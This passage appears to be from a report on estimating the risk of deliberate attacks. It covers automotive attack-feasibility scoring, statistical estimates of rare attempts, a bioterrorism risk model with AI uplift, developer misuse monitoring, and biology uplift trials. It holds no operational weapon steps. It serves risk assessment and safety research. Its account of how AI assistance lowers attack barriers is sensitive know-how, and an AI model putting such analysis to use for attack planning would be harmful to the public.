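where V depends on how remotely the attacker can act, C on how complex the attack is, P on what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether a user has to do something. All four are below 1, and higher values mean an easier attack. V is only 0.2 if the attacker has to touch the device. Even if everything else is as easy as possible, a physical attack then scores 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, about a quarter of what the same attack would score over the internet.

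The simplest method, called attack vector, uses distance alone: the more remotely someone can carry out the attack, the higher its feasibility.

An analyst then combines feasibility with impact, which also has four levels, to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If several attacks lead to the same harm, the analyst uses the most feasible one. Each company can choose its own formula or matrix. Costantino and colleagues criticise the standard for setting no threshold above which a company must act, so two manufacturers can find the same risk in the same part and treat it differently. Analysts also can't calibrate feasibility against a tolerable number of deaths per year, as functional safety engineers can with a risk graph, because feasibility has no unit of time.

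Car makers can also assign a part a cybersecurity assurance level, which depends on impact and attack vector. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes this level as a way to decide how thoroughly engineers should design, test and review the part. A companion specification, still in draft when Wooderson described it, adds a "targeted attack feasibility", which is how feasible an attack should be once the security measures are in place. HORIBA MIRA (2025), an automotive engineering firm, expected this to appear only as optional guidance.

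### How far the methods disagree

Costantino and colleagues cite a study by Powley and others at Coventry University, who compared the three methods in a draft of the standard and found them neither equivalent nor interchangeable. In Costantino and colleagues' own example, two of the methods give different ratings for the same attack. The attacker targets a car's electric window through the diagnostic port, a socket inside the car that mechanics use. This requires getting into the car, but only standard equipment and less than a week. Their ratings add up to 16 points on the standard's scale, which is medium feasibility. The attack-vector method puts the attack at the bottom of the scale because it requires physical access.

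Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, a 2025 DVCon Europe conference paper, also expect the three permitted methods to give different results, with attack vector furthest from the others. They did not measure this, but they did compare attack potential with HEAVENS, a method that many car companies already use. HEAVENS scores four of attack potential's five factors from 0 to 3 and leaves out time, so they set the points for time at half the sum of the other four. Across all 256 combinations of the four factors, they report that the two methods gave the same level in 189 cases, while HEAVENS gave a higher level in 55 and a lower one in 12. They found no difference of more than one level.

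The rules printed in the paper do not produce these figures. For example, an attack that needs strictly confidential information and difficult access, but no skill or special equipment, scores 11 + 10 = 21 points for attack potential. Another 10.5 for time brings it to 31.5, which is very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same attack 3 + 3 = 6, which the paper translates as medium, two levels higher. Of all the combinations, the printed rules rate 150 as very low feasibility by attack potential and at most 35 by HEAVENS, so the two methods can agree on at most 141, or 55%.

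Even perfect agreement would have shown little about real assessments, because both scores are based on the same four judgements. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to differ on those judgements.

### A car window before and after an AI assistant

The car window in Costantino and colleagues' example has a sensor that stops it from closing on someone's hand. An attacker who disabled the sensor over the car's network connection could cause a severe injury. Costantino and colleagues judge that this would require up to six months, a proficient attacker, restricted information, a moderate window of opportunity and specialised equipment. The attack has low feasibility on their own simplified scale, which gives each factor 1 to 4 points. The same judgements total 18 points on the standard's scale, which is medium feasibility.

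Now suppose a capable AI assistant lowers the time and expertise the attacker needs by one level each. These reductions are assumptions chosen to show how the score changes.

| Factor | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to six months: 4 | up to one month: 1 | The assistant speeds up reading, programming and finding mistakes |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | layman: 0 | It explains what the attacker would otherwise have to learn |
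| Knowledge of the target | restricted: 3 | restricted: 3 | It can gather public documents but not confidential ones |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | The attacker still needs access to the car |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 | The attacker still has to obtain it |
| Total | 18, medium | 12, high | |

The attack moves up a level only because the scores for time and skill both fall. If the assistant only saved time or only replaced skill, the total would be 15 and the rating would stay at medium. If it did both and could also work out the restricted information from public sources, the total would be 9.

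The attack through the diagnostic port already takes less than a week, so the assistant can only reduce the expertise needed. That brings the score down from 16 to 13, just low enough to count as high feasibility. Taking full control of the windows would need an expert, confidential information, difficult access and bespoke equipment, for a total of 34. The same assistant would reduce this to 28, which is still very low feasibility. Time and expertise account for at most 27 of the 57 points an attack can score on the car standard's scale. An assistant that only gives advice can't remove the rest unless it also finds a way to do without the access, equipment or secret information.

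The choice of scale matters here too. On the Common Criteria scale, the attack on the sensor would score 31 points if it took the full six months and 15 with the assistant. A product with no other known weakness would go from meeting AVA_VAN.5 to failing AVA_VAN.4 without any change to the product itself.

### What the points leave out

Attack feasibility does not depend on how many people want to attack. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reprogramming a car's engine controller. The attack vector method rates this attack as low feasibility because it requires physical access. Yet it is common, because the attackers are often the cars' owners, who want more power or lower running costs and can work on their cars for as long as they like.

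Part of this error is specific to the attack vector method. Scoring by attack potential would give the owner no points for the window of opportunity, since an owner has unlimited access. But even a perfect measure of effort would give the same rating to a modification that thousands of owners want and an equally easy one that nobody wants. Likewise in AI misuse, writing a fraudulent letter takes about as much effort as writing an insulting one to a stranger, but many more people can make a living from fraud. Oberti and colleagues try to account for demand, which the standard leaves out, by adjusting the ratings for how popular each kind of tampering is on Twitter. When they used only recent posts, a different attack route ranked highest.

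Adding points also assumes that the factors can substitute for each other at fixed rates. Common Criteria notes that some substitution is possible. For example, expertise or better equipment can save time. But a sum assumes that an attacker can make up for any barrier with other factors. On the car standard's scale, only time can move an attack out of the high feasibility band by itself. An attack that needed several kinds of custom-built equipment and nothing else would score 9 points, and the standard would rate it highly feasible even if almost nobody could get that equipment.

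Time causes a further problem because it partly depends on the other factors, which is why HEAVENS leaves it out. If an attack is slow mainly because the attacker has to learn a difficult subject, the sum counts that difficulty under both time and expertise. It then also counts an AI model's help twice, which may overstate the model's effect.

The total isn't a probability either. Nobody has shown how many times rarer an attack scoring 24 is than one scoring 14. The basic scoring also ignores how often an attack succeeds, so one that works once in a thousand attempts can get the same score as one that works every time, although an evaluator may argue for a different rating on these grounds. Adding up the points for each weakness separately also misses cases where several weaknesses are hard to exploit individually but much easier to exploit together.

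### Ratings that go out of date

Unlike a valve's failure rate, an attack's score can fall suddenly when someone releases a tool. Common Criteria accounts for this in its rules for products assembled from certified parts. The evaluator normally doesn't need to investigate publicly known weaknesses again, but must do so if new technology has made one much easier to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the evaluator's search and the final stage of the certifier's review.

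A search like that finds newly published weaknesses. It may not reveal that an old one now takes one month to exploit instead of six, because the description in the database can stay the same while AI models improve. Someone would have to repeat the scoring, especially for ratings near the edge of a band. In *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, Pickford, Attale and colleagues score one attack on a car's key fob at 14 points, 3 of them for expertise. That score is one point inside the medium feasibility band, so an assistant that made a layman as able as a proficient attacker would move the rating to high. Pickford and colleagues expect ratings to shift as attackers gain resources, and a car may stay on the road through many generations of AI models.

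### Why effort is still worth rating

The case for rating effort is that people can observe it, whereas intent is usually hidden until someone acts. An evaluator can carry out an attack in a laboratory and record how long it took and what equipment it needed, and another laboratory can repeat the work to check the score. Common Criteria sometimes requires evaluators to carry out the attack, when there is no other way to show that it is realistic. Analysts cannot test a stranger's intentions this way, and may never find out if they guessed wrong.

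Rating effort also avoids some of the problems that adaptive attackers cause for probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst does not need to predict which route an attacker will take into a product, because the rating is based on the easiest known route. If a new defence closes that route, the rating is based on the next easiest. This method accounts for adaptation within one product, but it doesn't show whether the attacker will give up or switch to another product.

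Evaluators often estimate the effort without performing the full attack, and they can't rate an attack that nobody has thought of. These limits reduce the advantage over guessing intent, though a doubtful estimate of effort can at least be tested. A score can also narrow the question about intent. The 18-point rating for the window sensor means that an attacker needs some skill, up to six months, specialised equipment and access to restricted information. Far fewer people meet those requirements than could use the assistant in the 12-point version. An analyst who wants a probability still has to find out how many people in each group would try.

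## Estimating how many people would try

In an estimate of deliberate attacks, the expected number of attempts takes the place of a failure rate:

expected attempts per year = number of capable people × yearly chance that any one of them tries

If 50,000 people could carry out an attack and each has a one in ten million chance of trying it in a given year, there will be on average 0.005 attempts a year, or one every 200 years. A company can count and test its valves, but nobody keeps a register of people who could carry out an attack, and the chance that one of them tries usually has to be estimated from very few past cases.

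### What two cases in thirty years can show

Statisticians often model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = (rt)^k × e^(−rt) / k!

Suppose an analyst finds two relevant attempts in the past 30 years. The simplest estimate is one attempt every 15 years, but the 90% interval runs from one every 85 years to one every 4.8 years, so the highest rate is about 18 times the lowest. At the lowest rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing two or more attempts in 30 years. At the highest, there would be a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer.

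A record with no attempts is only limited evidence that attempts are rare. If attempts happened once every ten years on average, the probability of a 30-year period with none would be e^(−3), or 5%. Thirty years without an attempt are therefore good evidence only against rates higher than one every ten years.

Dividing the number of attempts by the population doesn't narrow the interval. Two attempts among 20 million people over 30 years is a rate of one per 300 million person-years, but the upper end of the interval is still 18 times the lower end. The interval's relative width depends on the number of attempts, not on the number of people who made none. With 100 attempts on record, it would shrink to about 16% either side of the estimate.

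### Six quantities

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the AI policy non-profit GovAI, made a full estimate for one narrow kind of misuse: an epidemic that an individual or a group of up to five people causes deliberately, without direction from any organisation or state. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths. The estimate multiplies six quantities:

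- the number of people with a given level of training and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection
- the chance per year that such a person tries
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first three give the number of capable people, and the fourth is their intent, so the first four together give the expected number of attempts by people who could succeed.

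Righetti makes separate estimates for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The population figures are the most certain part of the estimates. American universities award about 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 years, a figure that allows for smaller classes in the past and forgotten skills, then by 60% for the share who could afford an attempt, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million. Similar calculations give about 150,000 people with biology PhDs and 200 million others.

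"Trying" means at least a month of serious effort, and many people who start will soon give up. Righetti compared how long past attackers spent on their plots, asked experts, and checked the results against studies of how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The fraction still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would still be trying after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. If an AI model cut the time an attack takes from a year to three months, four times as many people would last long enough to finish, even if no more people started.

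### Where the intent rates come from

Intent is the weakest part, as Righetti acknowledges. The study's estimates are 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, each with a range of at least a hundredfold. Since nobody has caused an epidemic this way, they come mainly from reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events.

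One class consists of people who pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one. A database of such cases lists 13 relevant pursuits of biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of the people whose education is known had at least a bachelor's degree. That suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million. A researcher who reviewed each case judged that about two STEM graduates might have switched to an epidemic agent. The only case she rated as strong was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a large organisation rather than a lone actor. Righetti's own definition excludes it because more than five people worked on its weapons.

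Another type of estimate starts from people's beliefs. Righetti estimates, partly from the size of online communities, that about 450,000 Americans hold views that could justify causing an epidemic, and then applies the fraction of other extremists who act violently. This gives one attempt per 2.1 billion adults per year, or about 0.0005 per million. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out anyone without an ideology.

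The comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents pulls the estimate up. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix uses the same 32 plots but gives a rate of one per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is close to 14 billion person-years. The main text's rate in effect includes the factor of 32 twice, which makes it more than 30 times too high. The appendix also gives a lower overall figure of 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the main text's rate for STEM graduates.

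If all three intent rates were 30 times lower, every probability of attack in the study would also be 30 times lower. At an intent rate of 0.03 per million per year, 20 million STEM graduates would make 18 attempts in 30 years, but Righetti counts about two in the historical record.

The higher rate could still be right if most attempts never become public. Abandoned plots and plots that police stop quietly rarely get into databases. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin. Public incidents in the United States imply about 0.3 attempts a year, but some specialists believe there are more than ten. Correcting for an undercount that large would raise the lower rate to about Righetti's estimate. However, that correction would rest on what specialists say about a different weapon, not on the count of assassination plots.

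The Poisson calculation also assumes a constant rate, which may not hold. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported attack could inspire several imitators at once, and an average over quiet decades would not reflect that risk.

### The result, multiplied by hand

Righetti then supposes that future AI models pass two tests, with no new safeguards in place. In a controlled trial, a model raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists considers satisfactory. Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

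These results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the multiplication many thousands of times with values drawn at random from each quantity's range. Readers can check the results by hand using the rounded point values in the study's summary. Arrows show what changes when the model passes the tests.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
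| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts a year by capable people | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0087 attempts a year without the AI model and 0.0688 with it. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.17% without the model and 1.4% with it.

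The study's summary table mislabels its third row. It describes the figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter that derives them presents them as success rates. Following the label would give success rates of 33%, 67% and 67%, and a result of 2.4% instead of 1.4%. The error is easy to miss because the first probability is 0.17% either way, as the lower success rate for PhDs cancels the higher rates for everyone else. Once AI has made the two larger groups more capable, they account for most of the total, so the differences no longer cancel.

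The gap between 1.4% and the simulated 1.05% has smaller causes. Other tables in the study give 26% instead of 33% for the two larger groups, which reduces the product to 1.1%. The median of a simulation can also differ from the product of single best guesses, especially when some of those guesses are above the middle of their ranges.

The result is a median, but someone who thinks a probability might be 0.2% or 10% should act on the average of the possibilities, which the high ones pull up. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, a common choice for quantities uncertain by factors of ten, the published intervals imply averages of about 0.4% and 3%. The study's "expected deaths" of 2,000 a year, rising to 14,000, are also medians, so the true expected values would be higher.

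### Intent that rises with capability

The table also shows that intent varies in Righetti's model. The rates for STEM graduates and others double when AI makes success more likely, because more people may try something they expect to work. If intent stayed the same, the hand calculation would give 0.8% with the AI model instead of 1.4%. Doubling the rates and leaving them unchanged are both guesses.

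By contrast, the second test does not change the calculation. Help with planning should make practical obstacles easier to overcome, but Righetti leaves the success rates for those obstacles unchanged. Righetti reasons that people who could do the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, while many who could do it only with AI are not, and that this difference roughly cancels the help they get.

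Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They were asked to spend about five hours on it. Each gave a range for every quantity, saw what the ranges implied, and could then give a different overall judgement. They later read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's figures.

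This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which may have anchored them. Some of their individual ranges also did not overlap. In a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who had not seen the estimates gave somewhat higher probabilities, but they also counted laboratory accidents. The reviewers were less certain about each later step in the chain. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

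### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In the hand calculation, biology PhDs account for 70% of capable attempts before the AI model. After it, they account for 18% and STEM graduates account for 63%. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) studied this kind of shift in general terms in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their risk chain, an actor has to pass every step between intent and a biological event. An actor's power determines their chance of passing each step, and there are far more weak actors than strong ones.

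To illustrate how the chain behaves with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors and ten strong actors all try. Each weak actor has a 30% chance of passing each step, and each strong actor has a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |

A successful attack probably comes from one of the ten strong actors if it takes seven steps or more, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one, and probably from a weak actor if it takes fewer. Sandberg and Nelson also concluded that the likely perpetrator is powerful, but that weak actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. An AI model that removes steps, or makes them easy enough to ignore, could therefore change which group an analyst should worry about.

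Montague (2023) instead describes the paper as arguing that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger, but the paper's abstract supports this only for short chains. Montague also reports the paper's caveat that one step much harder than the rest might overturn its conclusion. The model also assumes intent. If the ten strong actors were governments with good reasons not to attack, most of the attempts could come from weak actors even when the chain was long.

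Righetti's model leaves out states and organised groups, so the most capable actor it includes is someone with a biology PhD, and its total covers only part of the risk from biological misuse.

### What observed misuse shows

Estimates made before a model's release can be wrong about what people will want to do with it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, recall that in the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

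Their framework judges the likelihood of malicious use in three stages. The first, plausibility, is whether a model can do the harmful thing at all, even once. The second, performance, is how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with other tools, on the view that people are unlikely to choose a model that offers them no advantage. The third, observed use, is whether anyone does it. The framework shows which evidence bears on which quantity, but it doesn't produce a number. Only the third stage records attempts, while the first two assess capability, which affects intent only indirectly, much as in Righetti's model.

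Goldstein and Sastry examine observed use by asking what people did, who they were and how often they did it. A terrorist group might use a model to choose the time and place of an attack rather than for help with chemistry, and then tests of the model's chemistry would measure the wrong thing. One person asking once about a chemical weapon is very different from dozens of groups asking regularly, with follow-up questions that suggest they are acting on the answers.

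Developers are well placed to collect this evidence, because they can monitor requests to models that run on their own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but rates are hard to estimate from them. Suppose a developer bans 20 people in a year for seeking help with a serious attack. If its monitoring catches half of such people, and a third of all would-be attackers use its model, there were about 120 would-be attackers that year. If it catches only 5%, there were about 1,200. If the developer bans 40 people the next year, either attempts or detection may have doubled.

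A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many its monitoring catches. It can also compare the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose an automated classifier finds 40 would-be attackers, investigators following outside tips find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The classifier found 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40%, which suggests that the 40 it found are about 40% of all would-be attackers, for a total of about 100. Together, the two methods found 58, so they would have missed about 42.

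That calculation assumes that being missed by one method does not make someone more likely to be missed by the other. Skilled attackers may avoid both, in which case the estimate is too low and leaves out the most dangerous people. The developer also cannot observe anyone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that journalists and open-source investigators can fill some of this gap, for example by following criminal forums. The estimate can also be too high, because novelists, students and security researchers may ask questions that look like the start of an attack.

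Most genuine attempts would also come from people who could not succeed. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide before any help from AI, and only one in 300 of these would be by someone able to finish. The rest are still worth counting because they are evidence of intent, which analysts know least about, and are much more common than attacks. They also show how many people might become dangerous if a better model made them capable.

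### If skill and intent go together

Multiplying the number of capable people by an average rate of intent assumes that, within each group, capable people are as likely to try as everyone else. Nobody knows whether that is true. People who succeed in a demanding career may have more to lose and less reason for violence. But experts are more likely to think of an attack that uses their expertise and to expect it to work. For example, investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

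Righetti partly addresses this by giving each group its own rate, and assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates. Four reviewers argued that people with technical training are less likely to become extremists, and two argued that they are more likely. Righetti suggests that future models could link a person's chance of success to their chance of trying, which would at least make the assumed relationship explicit.

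Even after people are split into groups, those in a group who could do the work may be more or less likely to try than its average member. An estimate based on the average can therefore be wrong, but there is a limit to how far it can be too low. If 1% of a group could do the work and everyone who tries comes from that 1%, capable people are 100 times as likely to try as the average member, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. If 11% could do the work, the estimate can be too low by a factor of at most about nine. The more people an AI model makes capable, the smaller the largest possible underestimate. There is no such limit on overestimates, since capable people might never try at all.

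The link between capability and intent may also change as capability spreads. People who train as biologists spend years around teachers and colleagues, who may notice if someone has violent plans, and the long training may put off anyone without patience. Someone who becomes capable after a few months of help from an AI model doesn't go through that training. Even an exact measure of past intent among trained biologists might therefore be a poor guide to intent among the newly capable.

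## Measuring how much an AI model adds to an attacker's ability

Researchers can test how much a model would help people who attempted an attack, though they can't run an experiment on how many people would attempt one. They give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then ask both groups to do something difficult but harmless. Results so far range from no detectable uplift to more than three times as many correct answers. The studies tested different models on different tasks and reported uplift in different units.

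### Differences and ratios

Absolute uplift is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, and relative uplift is the first rate divided by the second. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 20% to 40%, the relative uplift is 2. But if 1,000 people make an attempt, the first rise means one more success and the second means 200 more. Absolute uplift can be just as ambiguous, because ten percentage points could be a rise from 1% to 11%, which is elevenfold, or from 50% to 60%, which is only 1.2-fold.

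Baseline risk is the risk without the AI model, and marginal risk is the risk the model adds. An analyst who knows the baseline can use either relative or absolute uplift. If the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same, the new risk is the baseline risk multiplied by the relative uplift. The number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the absolute uplift.

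Some studies report an odds ratio instead, because common statistical models produce one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When success is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative uplift. When success is more common, the odds ratio is further from 1. For example, if the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.7 although success is only twice as likely.

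### How a trial works

A RAND-led paper defines a human uplift study as one that measures how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo (abstract reproduced in Signature Science, 2026). The usual method, borrowed from medicine, is to recruit people whose skills resemble those of a particular group of potential attackers and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in qualities that nobody recorded, such as patience. The group without the model can still use the internet, as real attackers could.

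No participant makes a weapon. They work on proxy tasks, which are safe procedures that need similar skills, or they write plans for experts to grade. Ideally, the graders don't know who had access to the model. If few people are likely to finish, researchers also record how far each person gets.

The largest laboratory trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. In one group, 77 participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 participants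 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed the three central tasks.

### What the trials found

Earlier trials used written plans or answers. In 2024, RAND, a research institute, compared biological attack plans written by teams with and without a language model and found no significant difference. The same year, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. People who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

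Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence later that year in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found it preliminary, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency, and concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk.

Later trials have used much more capable models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. In April 2026 Anthropic published another trial in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published procedure.

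| Trial | Participants | Models | With the model, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36, in teams | Two language models | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 (PhDs) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the central tasks; relative uplift on a typical task 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
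| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Leading models of mid-2025 | About 17% against 5% accuracy; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Claude Mythos Preview | Average score 0.64 against 0.37 of the maximum |

The two figures for Hong and colleagues' trial seem to conflict. Only nine people finished all three central tasks, four with the AI models and five without. But those with the models did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all the tasks in a statistical analysis, which they had not planned before the trial. It gave the figure of 1.42 for a typical task and 1.32 for completing the central three.

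In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The design was also weaker than a reader might assume from the number of participants. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up six of the eight sets, and they alternated between working with and without the models instead of being assigned at random. The effect is still too large and consistent to dismiss, since it appeared in seven of the eight sets.

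A risk estimate needs an attacker's chance of success, and nobody knows how to convert the scores in Anthropic's trial into that. Markers checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these on average, and the best contained two. Nobody in either group wrote a protocol that would have worked as written, so by that standard the absolute uplift was zero. A better protocol still matters, because someone might find and correct two mistakes more easily than six.

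### Why computer results and laboratory results differ

Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of the same generation, yet the uplift was much larger on computer-based problems than in laboratory work. Part of the gap comes from the units, because the advantage in growing cells would be 1.8 instead of 1.25 if expressed as an odds ratio. The remaining difference is still large.

On many of Zhang and colleagues' problems, a model working alone scored higher than a novice using one, so a participant could often do well by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, participants had to turn the answer into physical work. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for techniques that are easier to show than to describe. Researchers call such skills tacit knowledge, and many have seen the need for it as a barrier that a chatbot can't remove.

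Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Hong's trial partly supports them. More than half of its internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

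*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, traced some of the failures to a simpler cause, bad advice. It studied the one task that people with the models completed less often than people without them. The task begins with choosing materials, which can be done entirely on a computer. Sixty people with the models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

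The success rate at the practical stage was therefore about 41%, roughly double the rate implied by the original count. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people with the models would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who accept wrong advice may also be clumsier in the laboratory. Still, fixing a model's mistakes could increase practical success even if nobody's manual skill improved.

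Many novices also used the models poorly. In Hong's trial, 40% of the participants with access to a model never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model explain what went wrong. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

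The comparison group also matters, because a model may well add less for people who already have the right document. Zhang's novices did better with AI on every problem set except one, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Scores on that set were 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without, though an omission in the instructions makes this result less reliable.

### What a null result leaves open

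Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

A finding of "no significant effect" therefore doesn't justify entering a relative uplift of exactly 1 in a risk estimate. Suppose the baseline is one successful attack every 1,000 years and uplift changes only the chance of success. If 1.42 and its interval applied to the whole attack, the estimate with the models would be one every 700 years, with a range from one every 1,350 years to one every 380. The data are compatible with the models slightly reducing an attacker's chances, and also with them raising the risk to more than two and a half times the baseline. An analyst who wants a cautious upper figure should use a value near 2.62, the top of the interval.

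That range spans a factor of only 3.5, whereas Righetti's estimates of intent span a factor of 100 or more. Even an inconclusive trial can therefore make uplift one of the better-known quantities in the calculation. But the 1.42 estimate applies to one task in an equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring the materials and setting up the laboratory, and they warn against using their results as a worst case.

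The absolute figures also rule out more than the ratio does. By a standard approximation, the nine successes are consistent with any effect from a ten-percentage-point drop in the completion rate to a seven-point rise. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not give these novices the ten-point increase used for future models in Righetti's estimate.

A developer deciding on safeguards may care more about the effects a test cannot rule out than about the average effect it finds. Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. That is consistent with Hong's result, because a trial can find a small average effect without ruling out a larger one.

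### How long a result stays valid

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. By the end of 2026, the models that most participants used were well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Hong's participants, and handle badly worded questions better.

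Findings about what AI can't do seem especially likely to go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. They tested models alone, not people using them, so their percentages don't apply directly to uplift trials. But a null result in such a trial often depends on similar model failures.

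If a model helps novices in a trial, a more capable successor probably will too, unless safeguards prevent it, but a successor might also help where the earlier model didn't. An old trial is therefore more useful as a lower limit on what current models can add than as an upper limit. Uplift from the same model can also grow after a trial ends, as people learn to use it and build tools around it.

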